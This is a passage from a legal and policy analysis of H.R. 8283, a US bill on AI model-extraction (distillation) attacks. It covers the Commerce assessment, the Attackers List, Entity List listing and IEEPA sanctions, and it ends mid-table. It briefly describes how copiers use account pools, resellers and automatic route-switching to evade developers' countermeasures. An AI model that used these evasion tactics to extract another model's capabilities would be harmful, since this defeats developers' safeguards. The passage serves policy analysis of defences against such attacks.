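Attacks would be hard to count because the bill doesn't define a single attack. Anthropic reported at least 151 million exchanges by Alibaba, mainly through two pools of accounts, and Commerce could count those as one attack, two attacks or many.

The consequences would be even harder to assess, because nobody has measured how much copying contributed to any particular Chinese model. In their September advisory, the NSA, CISA and FBI called distillation the "critical core" of six Chinese companies' model development. The published experiments don't support a claim that strong, and a careful assessment would have to test it.

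Commerce might also find little to report about foreign governments. The advisory alleges only probable knowledge of the campaigns, which isn't material assistance. After its February disclosure, Anthropic told Fox News that it had no evidence of direct coordination by the Chinese government.

### Consultation, reports and deadlines

While preparing the assessment, Commerce would have to consult the American developers that attackers had targeted, along with other companies, academics and industry bodies. The developers could decline. The consultation is meant to identify how attackers behave, how to defend against them and how to spot account sellers. The bill calls it "public consultation", but it doesn't require Commerce to invite public comments or hear from the companies under suspicion.

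Commerce would then report its findings to the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee. The report must be unclassified, though it may have a classified annex. The bill doesn't require anyone to publish even the unclassified part.

The table shows the calendar if the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027.

| Date | What Commerce would have to do |
|---|---|
| 30 June 2027 (day 180) | Complete the first assessment |
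| 30 July 2027 (day 210) | Report to Congress and publish guidance for developers |
| Around July 2028, 2029 and 2030 | Send Congress updates with any additional offenders |
| No fixed date | Reassess routinely, open a reporting channel for developers and publish the Attackers List |

IAPS thinks three years of updates is too short and would require them at least annually for five years. Even with annual updates, a lot can change between reports. Anthropic's count of DeepSeek's exchanges grew about eightyfold between its February and September disclosures.

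Between reports, Commerce would have to "routinely" look for new attacks, new account sellers and other important changes. The bill doesn't define "routinely" or set an end date. These reassessments would determine which companies the agencies consider for the Entity List.

### The reporting channel and the public guidance

Commerce would also have to set up a channel for owners of closed models to report attacks and account sellers "voluntarily, quickly, and confidentially". Commerce could compare reports from different developers, but the bill doesn't require it to tell them about matches.

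The channel would also be limited to owners of closed models. The September advisory recommends comparing activity across model developers, cloud platforms and the services that route requests to several models. A routing company with no model of its own could see part of a campaign that no developer sees, but it would have no right to use the channel. Commerce could still ask it for information during the consultation.

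IAPS also points out that the bill doesn't expressly let Commerce pass the reports to other agencies. It wants Congress to add that permission because other parts of the government would need the information to decide on sanctions. The omission could also hamper investigations, because the FBI and CISA, two of the three agencies behind the September advisory, belong to the Justice and Homeland Security departments, which aren't normally on the Operating Committee.

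The public guidance would describe the best ways to detect, prevent and respond to attacks. IAPS notes that the drafting is slightly inconsistent here, because the assessment would only have to examine detection. Commerce could start from the advice the agencies published in September. It might also have to write similar guidance under the AI Cyber Defense Act, the October proposal that Johnson reported, since the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) is part of Commerce.

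Maldonado wants NIST to go further and develop standards for detecting extraction, limiting API abuse and tracing attacks to their source. A tracing standard would be especially useful to Commerce, because each developer now decides how much evidence it needs before accusing a company by name.

### Who would be on the Attackers List?

The AI Model Extraction Attackers List, which WIRX describes as a "name and shame list", would appear on a public Commerce Department website. It would give information about "specific individuals and entities of concern" identified in the assessments as having conducted or directed attacks in the past year. A laboratory that hired someone else to send the queries would therefore be included.

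An engineer who sent them for an employer could also be named. Anthropic says it traced some of DeepSeek's accounts to individual researchers, and the bill would not stop Commerce from publishing such people's names.

Commerce would identify account sellers in its assessment and report them to Congress, and the agencies could consider them for the Entity List. But a seller would belong on the Attackers List only if it also conducted or directed an attack, for example by collecting a model's replies to train a model of its own. The Attackers List would also exclude government bodies that only paid for an attack and companies that tried to extract a model's capabilities but failed.

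"In the past year" is ambiguous, and the date Commerce counts back from could decide who is listed. If it counted back from 30 June 2027, the list could include Alibaba, Moonshot, DeepSeek and Zhipu for the campaigns that Anthropic says they ran in July 2026, but not Xiaomi for its campaign of March and April 2026. If it counted back from publication in August 2027, it would need evidence of newer attacks for all five. A one-year limit gives companies a reason to stop, but a company that hides a campaign for long enough can avoid being listed for it.

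The bill has Commerce publish the list "for up to 5 years" but sets no minimum. The five-year limit could apply to the whole list or to each name. A company that stopped copying in 2027 might stay on the website until 2032 or be removed within a week.

Officials can already accuse companies publicly, as Michael Kratsios did when he named Moonshot on X in July. An Anthropic representative told Fox News that naming laboratories could prompt "thoughtful government action", or at least engagement with the companies. The list carries no penalty of its own, so the main change would be that naming becomes compulsory. Commerce would have to include every company it had identified as a recent attacker, even if the White House wanted to avoid giving offense before a summit. But the bill sets no deadline for the first list, so officials could delay it without clearly breaking the law.

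### The move from State to Commerce

The version Huizenga introduced divided the work between the State and Commerce Departments. State would have carried out the first assessment and published the Attackers List. Commerce would have handled the consultation, the reports to Congress, the reassessments, the reporting channel and the guidance. The split was awkward because Commerce would have consulted experts for an assessment that State was writing, then reported State's findings to Congress a month later.

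Huizenga's amendment, which the committee adopted by voice vote on 22 April, moved the State Department's tasks in section 4 to the Commerce Department, and the June text kept the change. Some descriptions of the bill are therefore out of date, including FDD Action's 30 June endorsement, which still assigns the assessment to the Secretary of State.

The amendment lists word substitutions without explaining them. IAPS calls it a "technical amendment", and its most likely purpose is to tidy up the division of work.

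Commerce would gather the developers' evidence, decide who was an attacker and publish the names. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would then bring companies before the committee that votes on the Entity List. Keeping the work in one department should make it faster and reduce the number of officials who handle confidential information. But it would remove a check, because the department that runs the export penalties would also make the initial finding, instead of State. State would still take part through the Operating Committee, and Commerce would presumably need its help with the diplomatic strategy.

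A Senate bill, the China AI Power Report Act, would instead have the secretaries of commerce and state jointly assess China's AI capabilities, according to IANS's *US senators target China tech loopholes* (2026). Jon Husted and Mark Warner introduced it in August. The first report would be due within 180 days, with annual reports for three years, and would cover attempts to acquire intellectual property illicitly. If Congress passed both bills, Commerce would prepare two overlapping assessments on nearly the same timetable.

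### How sure would Commerce have to be?

The bill sets no standard of proof for putting a company on the list. It doesn't require Commerce to warn the company, hear its side or publish the evidence, and it provides no procedure for getting off the list. The April amendment and the June text left all of this unchanged.

As written, the bill would allow Commerce to name companies when it is 60 per cent sure about each one, or to wait until it is 95 per cent sure. If its confidence is well founded, about four in ten companies named at 60 per cent would be innocent, compared with about one in twenty at 95 per cent.

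Maldonado objects that the list would probably rely on what AI companies disclose, with no independent verification. She warns that listings based on opaque evidence could harm wrongly identified organizations and invite legal challenges from abroad. Much of the public evidence does come from the accused companies' competitors. Just Security reports that in 2024 Microsoft's security researchers saw people allegedly affiliated with DeepSeek taking large amounts of data through OpenAI's API. Microsoft isn't independent either, since it is a major investor in OpenAI and sells AI services itself.

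The government may have intelligence that supports the companies' accusations, but it makes mistakes too. The September advisory's entry on DeepSeek contains impossible dates, which readers can spot only because the agencies published them. Readers couldn't check for such errors in a list that gave only names.

It would also do little to persuade other governments. Lawfare reported that the Chinese Embassy in Washington has called the White House's accusations "pure slander", and an ally that Washington wanted to enlist would have to decide which government to believe.

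An accused company might still be able to sue. Xiaomi did so in 2021, after the Pentagon labelled it a Chinese military company. A federal judge blocked the resulting restrictions on American investment, and the Pentagon then dropped the label. But Xiaomi could afford a lawsuit and had American investors to lose. A small laboratory with no business in the United States might struggle to get a court to hear its case.

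Maldonado proposes requiring a public summary of the evidence for each listing, while still protecting classified sources and methods. But even a summary could help the copiers. The September advisory says Chinese companies check the quality of the models' replies for signs of countermeasures and switch routes automatically when a developer blocks them. If Commerce revealed that a shared payment card had linked a group of accounts, the copiers would use different cards in their next campaign.

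This is a good reason to withhold how investigators linked the accounts, but a weaker one for withholding which model the company copied, when, roughly how many exchanges it made and how confident the agencies are. Anthropic already publishes much of this about the companies it accuses.

The bill's confidentiality clause is a bigger obstacle to Maldonado's proposal. Commerce may not disclose a developer's confidential information in the list without that developer's express permission, so an American company could supply the evidence against a competitor and then refuse to let Commerce publish it. For the proposed summaries to work, Congress would have to create an exception or forbid Commerce to list a company when it couldn't publish an adequate summary. Congress could add a standard of proof and a way to request removal without revealing anything about detection methods, so the need for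 secrecy is not a reason to leave them out.

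## What would the Entity List do to an offender?

The Entity List is the Commerce Department's list of foreign companies, people and other parties to whom nobody may send specified American goods, software or technology without a licence. BIS maintains it under the Export Administration Regulations, which cover most commercial exports. A listing would make it harder for a Chinese laboratory to buy equipment, but it probably wouldn't stop the laboratory from querying Claude or ChatGPT. H.R. 8283 doesn't guarantee a listing, because section 5(a) requires only a vote. The section's wording may also leave out the companies that American developers have already accused.

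### The legal test

BIS's *§ 744.11 License requirements that apply to entities* lets the government add a foreign party to the Entity List only if it has reasonable cause to believe, "based on specific and articulable facts", that the party has acted against US national security or foreign policy interests, or poses a significant risk of doing so. This standard is much lower than the proof required for a criminal conviction. The bill sets no such standard for the Attackers List, so the government might have enough evidence to name a company publicly but too little to put it on the Entity List.

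The regulation's examples of such activities include supporting terrorists, supplying weapons and obstructing American officials' checks on how foreign buyers use their purchases. Copying an AI model isn't among them, and the bill doesn't add it, but other activities can qualify too. The bill's opening statement calls extraction attacks a threat to national security, which would help to justify a listing. The agencies could also rely on something else the company had done, such as work for the Chinese military.

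BIS can list a company partly because its government keeps refusing to cooperate with those checks. But it can't use this regulation to list a US person, which should rule out listing a Chinese laboratory's American subsidiary.

### Who decides

The End-User Review Committee decides which companies go on the Entity List. Commerce chairs it, the State, Defense and Energy departments are members, and the Treasury takes part where appropriate. Any of these agencies can propose a company. BIS's *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744* gives the committee 30 days to vote on a proposal, unless all members agree to postpone the vote. Adding a company takes a majority vote, but removing one or changing its entry takes a unanimous vote. CustomsMobile's copy of *Supplement No. 5 to Part 744*, checked in August 2026, has the same membership and voting requirements.

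If four departments vote, three can list a company over the fourth's objection, but any one department can later block its removal. A department that loses a vote can appeal to two higher committees in turn, and then to the President. A tie also goes up to the next level.

A company can ask in writing to come off the Entity List, whereas the bill gives those on the Attackers List no way to request removal. BIS may remove a company that has stopped the conduct and is unlikely to resume it. If the committee refuses, the company can't use BIS's ordinary appeal procedure, and the law firm Squire Patton Boggs notes that the committee has historically been reluctant to grant removals. A laboratory that stopped copying models might therefore stay on the list for years.

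### What a listed company can't buy freely

Each entry on the list specifies which items need a licence and how BIS will judge applications. A broad entry covers everything "subject to the EAR", meaning everything BIS has power to control, including ordinary American goods that are on no control list, such as office printers. BIS also withdraws nearly all the licence exceptions that let exporters ship some controlled goods without applying.

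The restrictions cover exports from the United States, shipments between foreign countries and transfers within one country. A Shanghai dealer would need a US licence to sell a used American server to a listed laboratory in the same city, though BIS might never learn of the sale. The laboratory can't lawfully avoid the rule by having someone else place the order, because it would still be the end user.

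Advanced chips are the most valuable of these goods for an AI developer, but companies headquartered in China already need a licence for them, whether or not they are listed, as BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) explains. A listing could make BIS more likely to refuse a licence, but a company that smuggles its chips doesn't apply for one. In the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *South and Central Asia Subcommittee Chairman Bill Huizenga Delivers Opening Remarks* (2026), the bill's sponsor cites a Reuters report that DeepSeek trained its latest model on smuggled Nvidia Blackwell chips. He adds that the administration wanted a 77 per cent increase in BIS's budget, mostly for enforcement, but the Senate agreed to only 23 per cent.

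A listing would probably hurt some of the accused companies much more than others. DeepSeek mainly needs computing equipment, but Xiaomi sells phones, many of which use processors from the American company Qualcomm. A broad listing could therefore damage Xiaomi's main business over one of the smaller campaigns that Anthropic has reported. The committee chooses the licence requirements for each entry, so it could avoid this by restricting only some items. The French start-up that broke OpenAI's terms would lose more access to chips than a Chinese laboratory would, because it doesn't already face the chip controls on companies based in China.

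### Goods made outside the United States

American rules also reach some foreign products. Under BIS's *Part 734*, a foreign-made product sold to China generally comes under the regulations if controlled American parts make up more than 25 per cent of its value. Suppose a German company builds a $100,000 machine for a listed laboratory. The company would need a licence if the machine contained $30,000 of controlled American parts, but usually not if it contained $20,000. For some sensitive products, any controlled American content is enough.

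Under the foreign direct product rule, the regulations can also cover a product with no American parts if a foreign factory makes it using certain American technology, software or equipment. Whether the Entity List version of the rule applies depends on both the product and the company that will receive it. BIS marks the companies it covers with numbered footnotes. For companies marked with footnote 5, for example, the rule restricts foreign-made equipment for manufacturing chips.

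Section 5(a) doesn't mention footnotes, so the committee could list an offender without this extra reach. That would matter less for the most advanced AI chips, because a separate foreign direct product rule covers them worldwide, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster.

### What a listing leaves open

The Entity List restricts what a company receives. It doesn't freeze the company's money, which would require sanctions, and it doesn't by itself stop Americans from using what the company makes. An American firm that downloads a listed laboratory's open weights and runs them on its own servers exports nothing. The export regulations also generally don't cover published software. This helps explain how Chinese open-weight models became widely used across the American economy, as the House Homeland Security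 Committee found, even though one of the leading developers is on the list.

Using the laboratory's own online service is riskier. An American who asks it for a recipe isn't exporting anything that BIS controls. But a company's unpublished source code is normally subject to the regulations, so a programmer who pastes it into a listed laboratory's chatbot may well need a licence.

The same distinction makes it hard to say whether a listing would cover the laboratory's use of Claude. Claude's weights stay on Anthropic's computers, so answering a question doesn't export the model. The regulations exclude information that isn't "technology", which roughly means the know-how for developing, making or using a product. They would therefore not cover a solution to a competition mathematics problem. New computer code might be covered, because BIS could treat it as unpublished American software. Distillers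 collect a great deal of code, so Congress or BIS would need to settle whether the regulations cover it if they wanted a listing to block distillation directly.

### Renting chips instead of buying them

A company can also use American chips by renting time in someone else's data centre. BIS tightened the rules on this for Chinese companies on 19 November 2026, whether or not they are on the Entity List. A supplier now needs a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if it knows the centre will provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters in Macau or in countries under US arms embargoes, which include China and Russia. BIS will judge applications case by case.

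The threshold is 12 million in total processing performance, a measure that combines the chips' speed with the precision of their calculations. Nvidia's H100 chip, announced in 2022, scores about 15,800, so about 760 of them would reach the threshold. Morrison Foerster explains that BIS adds together data centres that are linked and operate as one. A laboratory that spread its work over several unconnected centres might therefore stay below the threshold, though training a large model that way would be much harder.

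Data centres that were already providing this much computing power have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face future restrictions. BIS is taking public comments until January, so it may still change the rule. The rule probably cuts a Chinese copier off from more computing power than an Entity List entry would. But it doesn't restrict chatbot replies, and it removed the separate export classification that the Biden administration created for AI model weights.

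### What section 5(a) requires

Huizenga's bill, as introduced, would give the head of BIS and the committee 210 days after enactment to decide by majority vote whether offenders "should be added to the Entity List". If they voted yes, BIS would still have to publish the new entry, and neither the bill nor the committee's rules set a deadline for that.

Reuters reported in June 2026 that an interagency committee had approved DeepSeek, the memory-chip maker CXMT and others for the Entity List the year before, according to Global Times' *US reportedly moves to hold off blacklisting DeepSeek* (2026). The administration had not listed them. Stan (2026), in *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms*, attributes the delay to a wish to avoid friction with Beijing. If the report is right, a compulsory vote on DeepSeek could repeat a decision the agencies had already made and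 the White House had chosen not to carry out.

The timing is a more basic problem. The House text requires a vote on companies that, "after the date of the completion of the assessment", conducted attacks or facilitated them through fraudulent account networks. These are the companies that Commerce identifies in its later, routine reassessments, yet the vote is due only 30 days after the deadline for the first assessment.

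Suppose again that the President signed the bill on 1 January 2027 and the agencies finished the first assessment on its deadline, 30 June. By 30 July, a new attack would have to occur, Commerce would have to trace it to a company, and the committee would have to vote. Tracing a campaign through a reseller takes time, and the committee's ordinary rules allow 30 days for the vote alone. If the agencies finished the assessment early, on 1 April, there would be 120 days for these steps, but only attacks after 1 April would count.

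The committee would not have to vote on a company that appeared only in the first assessment. If Alibaba had stopped copying by the end of 2026, for example, the first assessment could still identify it as an attacker, and the President could freeze its property. Section 5(a) would not require the committee to consider it for the Entity List, although BIS could propose it under existing powers. The committee would have to vote if Alibaba began another campaign after the assessment and Commerce identified it in time.

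Leaving companies from the first assessment out of the vote seems more likely to be a drafting mistake than a deliberate chance for them to stop before they faced export restrictions. The sanctions clause, section 5(b), covers companies from both the first assessment and the later ones, so the bill would expose past offenders to sanctions, the harsher penalty, while sparing them a vote on export restrictions.

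The bill is also unclear about what happens after day 210. The reassessments would continue indefinitely, but section 5(a) sets only one voting deadline. An agency could read that deadline as the start of a continuing duty, or conclude that a company it identified on day 211 needed no vote. Congress could solve both problems by requiring a vote within a fixed time after Commerce identifies each company, including those in the first assessment. It would need to set a separate deadline for publication if it wanted a successful vote to lead to a listing.

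### Subsidiaries and the 50 per cent rule

The committee would also vote on an offender's affiliates, which section 5(a) defines by ownership of 50 per cent or more "in the aggregate, directly or indirectly". The clause doesn't specify which company must own the other. It seems to cover an offender's subsidiaries, but it could also cover a parent company, such as DeepSeek's owner, High-Flyer.

Under the bill, the committee would have to decide whether to add these affiliates. BIS has written a broader rule that would restrict them automatically. The Affiliates Rule of September 2025 extended the restrictions to foreign companies at least half owned, directly or indirectly, by one or more parties on the Entity List or certain other lists, according to Skadden's *BIS Suspends Affiliates Rule for One Year* (2025). If one listed company owned 30 per cent of a data-centre business and another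 owned 25 per cent, the rule would cover the business because their combined stake was 55 per cent, even if BIS had never named it.

BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year on 10 November 2025 as part of a trade deal with China. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension through 10 January 2027. According to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026), China made a matching concession by suspending its own controls on 16 American entities for another two months, to carry out what the two sides had agreed in trade talks. The rule's future may therefore depend more on those talks than on what the affiliates do.

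While the Affiliates Rule is suspended, the restrictions apply only to the entities and addresses on the list, according to the law firm Fenwick. A listed laboratory's unlisted subsidiary can lawfully buy American equipment for its own use, subject to other export controls, but not for its parent. BIS can tell an exporter to get a licence for a particular buyer if there is an unacceptable risk that the buyer is a front for a listed company. But BIS has to notice the buyer first, whereas the Affiliates Rule would make the exporter responsible for finding out who owns it.

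The bill's 50 per cent test wouldn't restore the Affiliates Rule. If the rule stayed suspended, a laboratory could create a subsidiary after the committee's vote, and the committee would have to add that company to the list separately.

### Zhipu after the listing

Zhipu is an example of a broad listing. BIS added ten companies in the group to the Entity List on 16 January 2025 (Federal Register, 2025). The government said their AI research advanced China's military modernization, and did not mention copying American models. Exporters need a licence to send these companies any item subject to US export regulations, and BIS reviews applications with a presumption of denial. The entries have no footnotes extending the licence requirement to additional foreign-made goods.

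Zhipu said at the time that the listing wouldn't have a big impact on its business, according to Yicai Global's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist*. It has since released strong open-weight models, including GLM-4.7 and GLM-5.2, whose outputs other researchers have used to train their own models. In September 2026, an American developer reported that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete, working attacks on software flaws by itself. The House Homeland Security Committee puts the model's ability close to that of Mythos Preview, an American model considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier.

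After the listing, Zhipu could still get computing power by using equipment it already had, buying Chinese chips or renting capacity from others. Zhipu said in January 2026 that it had trained GLM-Image, a model that generates pictures, entirely on Huawei chips. That is evidence that it could train a model on Chinese hardware, but it doesn't show which chips Zhipu used to train its much larger language models. The House committees also report that leading Chinese developers receive subsidized computing power.

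Even Huawei's chips depended partly on foreign manufacturing. Huizenga said in his February remarks that the components Huawei smuggled from the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC in 2024 were enough for about 1.5 million AI chips of Huawei's best kind. The effectiveness of restrictions on a laboratory such as Zhipu therefore depends heavily on how well BIS controls the companies that supply it.

Zhipu was still building competitive models at least 20 months after it was added to the Entity List. The listing may still have held it back, because Zhipu might have trained better models, or trained them sooner, with easier access to American equipment. Comparing it with DeepSeek, which was still off the list in June 2026, wouldn't show whether the listing had an effect, since both companies faced the controls on advanced chips and they differ in many other ways. A fair test would need figures for the equipment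 that Zhipu tried to buy and couldn't, and for what it paid to replace it.

The evidence is clearer that a listing doesn't necessarily prevent copying. The campaign against Claude that Anthropic attributes to Zhipu took place in June and July 2026, about a year and a half after BIS listed the company. Anthropic's ban on use from China hadn't kept Zhipu out, and the listing gave Anthropic no new way to recognize Zhipu's accounts.

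## What would sanctions under emergency economic powers do?

Section 5(b) of H.R. 8283 would let the President impose blocking sanctions under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), the 1977 law behind most American sanctions. Blocking sanctions freeze a company's property and forbid Americans to deal with it. They are the harshest penalty in the bill and go much further than an Entity List entry, because they stop payments and services as well as goods. Their effect on Americans who use Chinese open-weight models is uncertain, because no court has decided whether running a blocked company's published model counts as dealing in its property.

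### From a declared emergency to a frozen account

The President first declares a national emergency over a foreign threat to American security, foreign policy or the economy. The threat must be "unusual and extraordinary", according to a federal court opinion on FindLaw, but courts rarely second-guess the President's judgment that it is. The declaration lapses after a year unless the President renews it.

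The President then signs an executive order describing whom to sanction and why, and normally leaves the daily work to the Treasury's Office of Foreign Assets Control (OFAC). OFAC writes regulations that define the order's terms, and adds names to its public lists. These steps can be years apart. According to the law firm Sidley (2024), President Obama issued orders in 2015 and 2016 targeting certain cyber activities and support for North Korea. OFAC wrote regulations defining words such as "property" and "interest", and in 2022 it relied on them to sanction Tornado Cash, software that makes cryptocurrency payments hard to trace.

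Once OFAC publishes a sanctioned company's name, banks do much of the enforcement. An American bank that holds the company's money must move it to a blocked account and report it to OFAC. The company still owns the money but can't use it without a licence.

The freeze also covers some companies that OFAC never names. CTILS's *U.S. Sanctions Evasion Crackdown* explains that under OFAC's 50 Percent Rule, a company counts as blocked if blocked parties together own at least half of it. If High-Flyer owned at least half of DeepSeek, blocking High-Flyer would also block DeepSeek. The rule doesn't extend to a blocked company's owners, so blocking DeepSeek wouldn't block High-Flyer.

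### What a blocked AI company would lose

A Chinese laboratory may own little in the United States, so the ban on dealing with it would probably hurt more than the freeze.

If a Brazilian company owed Moonshot $50,000 for using its API and paid in dollars, the transfer would probably pass through a bank in New York, because foreign banks usually settle dollar payments through accounts at American banks. The New York bank would have to freeze the money. Paying in yuan would avoid this problem, so Moonshot could keep many of its foreign customers. Its American customers, however, would have to stop paying it in any currency.

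An American cloud provider could not rent computers to the company, however few chips were involved, whereas the November export rule on data centres applies only above a threshold. Selling the company access to Claude or ChatGPT would also be illegal.

American investors could not sell their shares in a blocked AI company, collect dividends or put in more money without a licence. Investors can also be sanctioned. OFAC's *Protecting American Intellectual Property Act of 2022 (PAIPA) Designations* (2026), a notice of sanctions under a separate law on trade-secret theft, includes two venture-capital funds among its Chinese targets. At the same time, OFAC licensed Americans to wind down existing business with some of the targets, and it would probably do the same if it blocked an AI company.

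Apple and Google would probably have to remove the company's apps from their stores, although the company or its users might challenge this in court. President Trump issued an order under IEEPA against TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app, in August 2020. Two courts blocked the order because of exceptions in IEEPA, according to the Congressional Research Service (2023). Those decisions might not protect a chatbot, because it writes its replies on demand, whereas TikTok's users share videos they have made.

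Blocking a large group such as Alibaba would do damage well beyond AI. Section 5(b) lacks the exception for importing goods that the October sanctions have. If the President blocked Alibaba without adding that exception, Americans could not lawfully shop on AliExpress, its international shopping site.

The Congressional Budget Office expects the sanctions to cost American businesses well under $214 million a year, because it thinks they would affect few people or companies. It published this estimate on 28 May 2026, about a month before Anthropic accused Alibaba. The estimate looks reasonable if the President blocks only a few small laboratories, but blocking Alibaba alone could cost American investors and businesses much more.

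### What section 5(b) allows

The bill would allow, but not require, the President to block the property of any entity of concern that Commerce identifies, in any of its assessments, as an attacker or a seller of accounts. The Attackers List's one-year limit doesn't apply to this power, so a Chinese company that stopped copying in 2025 might stay off the public list in 2027 but still have its property frozen. Individuals can also be entities of concern, so the President could freeze an engineer's American brokerage account.

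The clause may also cover government bodies. Commerce's first assessment would identify any that had helped the attackers, but section 5(b) refers only to the part of that assessment about attackers and account sellers, while it refers to later assessments in full. Read literally, the President could block a Chinese ministry that Commerce first identified in 2028 but not one it identified in 2027. This is probably a cross-referencing mistake.

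In the version Huizenga introduced, the President would act "through the Secretary of State". The June text drops those words, so the President could give the job to the Treasury. The original arrangement could also have worked. The State Department imposed the October sanctions, according to *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex* (2026), an Associated Press story, while the Treasury's OFAC updated the list and issued the licences.

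Both versions have the same three exceptions:

- The United States may admit foreigners when its agreement with the United Nations, or another international obligation, requires it. Since section 5(b) contains no visa ban, this would do little, and the drafters probably copied it from a bill that had one.
- Americans may sell food, farm products, medicine and medical devices, and may provide humanitarian aid along with the payments and transport it needs. An American farm could still sell almonds to Alibaba.
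- Authorized intelligence, law enforcement and national security work may continue. For example, an intelligence agency could pay for a Kimi account in order to study the model.

### Penalties, including for the companies that were copied

Anyone who violates the sanctions, tries or conspires to violate them, or "causes" a violation would face IEEPA's penalties. Foreigners could therefore be penalized for causing someone else's violation. For example, if the Brazilian company disguised its payment so that the New York bank let it through, it would have caused the bank to break the law.

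According to the opinion on FindLaw, the Act's basic maximum penalties are a civil fine of $250,000 and, for crimes, a fine of $1 million and twenty years in prison. Prison is possible only for wilful violations. The Treasury adjusts the civil maximum for inflation and set it at $377,700 in January 2025, but the limit is twice the value of the transaction if that is higher. An American company that kept paying Moonshot $20,000 a month for a year would have made twelve prohibited payments totalling $240,000, and could face civil fines of up to about $4.5 million.

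OFAC can impose civil fines without proving that the violator knew what it was doing. If DeepSeek were blocked, OFAC could in principle fine Anthropic for answering prompts from a DeepSeek account, even if Anthropic had no idea whose account it was. A large fine seems unlikely, since OFAC considers a company's precautions and punishing the victim would embarrass it. But a developer that used the bill's confidential channel to report a copying campaign would also be reporting its own dealings with a blocked company, and its lawyers might advise it to say less. OFAC could prevent this by issuing a licence that protected developers who reported promptly.

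### Would the President still need to declare an emergency?

The President could probably impose sanctions under the bill only if a declared national emergency covered the threat. Section 5(b) lets the President act "pursuant to" the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which has that requirement. When Congress wants to waive it, it usually does so expressly. The Magnitsky Act of 2012, which sanctions Russians involved in the death of the tax adviser Sergei Magnitsky, contains such a waiver, but neither version of H.R. 8283 does.

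Even if section 5(b) still requires the President to declare an emergency, it would connect the sanctions to Commerce's findings and set out the exceptions. This weakens the argument that no declaration is required. That argument relies on courts trying to avoid readings that leave a clause with no effect. The President could already declare an emergency and block the same companies without the bill, so a clause that still required a declaration would add almost nothing to the President's powers.

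No court has ruled on this question. A President could avoid it by declaring an emergency over model extraction, or perhaps by relying on an emergency already in force. Congress could settle it with a one-line amendment.

### An American start-up running a blocked company's model

Suppose the President blocks Moonshot while an American start-up is running Kimi K3 on its own servers to answer customers' emails. The start-up downloaded the weights for free, pays Moonshot nothing and sends it no data. It isn't clear whether the start-up would have to stop using the model.

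The question could affect many companies. *Open-Weight Diplomacy* (Sharma, 2026) reports that Moonshot released K3's weights on 27 July 2026. American companies run Chinese models themselves to cut costs and keep their data in-house, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump administration reportedly reviving push to ban Chinese AI models*. In July, Hugging Face, a popular American host for open models, ran Zhipu's GLM-5.2 on its own hardware to investigate a break-in. Lawfare reports that the safeguards on leading American models had hindered the investigation. Zhipu was on the Entity List but not under blocking sanctions, so Hugging Face didn't have to answer the question.

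**Is the model Moonshot's property?** IEEPA lets the President block only transactions that involve property in which a foreign party has an interest. OFAC defines property broadly, to include contracts, copyrights and services. In the nearest precedent, the Tornado Cash case, the Fifth Circuit Court of Appeals ruled in November 2024 that OFAC could not block the parts of the software that nobody could change any longer. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Fifth Circuit Rejects OFAC Sanction of Tornado Cash Crypto Code* (2024), the court reasoned that nobody could own that code or stop others from using it. The start-up could make a similar argument, because Moonshot cannot delete or switch off the start-up's copy.

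But Moonshot has kept more than the creators of Tornado Cash did. It may own copyright in the weights, though that is unsettled, and the start-up uses them under a licence. BakerHostetler's *Victory for Tornado Cash as Court Rules Sanctions Were Unlawful* (2024) notes that the court found the Tornado Cash code didn't fit even OFAC's own definition of property, because it was neither a contract nor a service. A licence looks much more like a contract. BCLP's *Fifth Circuit Rules OFAC Cannot Sanction Tornado Cash* also expresses doubt that the ruling helps where somebody keeps some control.

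The ruling binds federal courts only in Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, so a start-up in San Francisco couldn't rely on it. The Treasury took Tornado Cash off its list in March 2025, according to K2 Integrity's *The Tornado Cash Delisting and Sanctions Compliance Implications for Crypto*, and the Supreme Court never considered the question. The Treasury still claims broad discretion over software its developers can change, according to a report described in CryptoSlate's *OFAC keeps developers in the crosshairs despite Tornado Cash delisting*.

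OFAC was less strict with people who only handled the code. In September 2022, while the sanctions were in force, it told Americans they could copy Tornado Cash's open-source code, post it online and teach with it, as long as they made no prohibited transaction with Tornado Cash itself. This guidance helps the start-up's case, although running a model for profit goes further than publishing or teaching code.

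IEEPA's exemption for informational materials might protect downloading K3 but not paying Moonshot to run it. The law doesn't let the President ban the import or export of such materials, which include books and films, whatever their format. OFAC's regulations usually limit the exemption to works that already exist at the time of the transaction, and exclude work made to order. A published file of weights already exists, but an API reply doesn't exist until a customer asks for it.

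It's harder to decide whether weights are informational. Moonshot published them to the whole world, like a book, but the start-up runs them instead of reading them, which makes them more like a machine part. No court or agency has settled this. H.R. 8283 would leave the exemption in place, while the Congressional Research Service notes that several of the bills aimed at TikTok would have removed IEEPA's exceptions.

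The start-up would be at much greater risk if it had a relationship with Moonshot. Paying for technical support or a commercial licence would clearly be a prohibited transaction, and sending Moonshot a correction to its code might count as providing a service. The scope of "services" is already in dispute in a lawsuit over sanctions on the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court. The ACLU (2025) argued that a ban on services to the prosecutor restricted speech based on its content. The government replied that any effect on speech was incidental and that IEEPA's exemption already protected information.

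Hugging Face and other American sites that distribute models would probably have to close Moonshot's account, because hosting its official page is a service to Moonshot. Whether they could keep copies of K3 that other people had uploaded is as uncertain as the start-up's position.

The start-up has the better argument if it keeps running a copy it already has and has no dealings with Moonshot. But each of its defences is untested, and many companies would switch models to be safe. Nearly 200 American start-ups opposed broad restrictions on open-weight models in the summer of 2026, according to TechRepublic's *Silicon Valley Splits Over Chinese AI as Washington Weighs New Controls*. OFAC could remove the uncertainty by issuing a general licence to use published weights, or Congress could add that exception to section 5(b).

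### The bill's three measures compared

The table follows the June version of the bill and assumes that OFAC would apply its usual 50 Percent Rule.

| | Attackers List | Entity List | Blocking sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | Commerce, with the other export-policy agencies | End-User Review Committee, by majority vote | The President |
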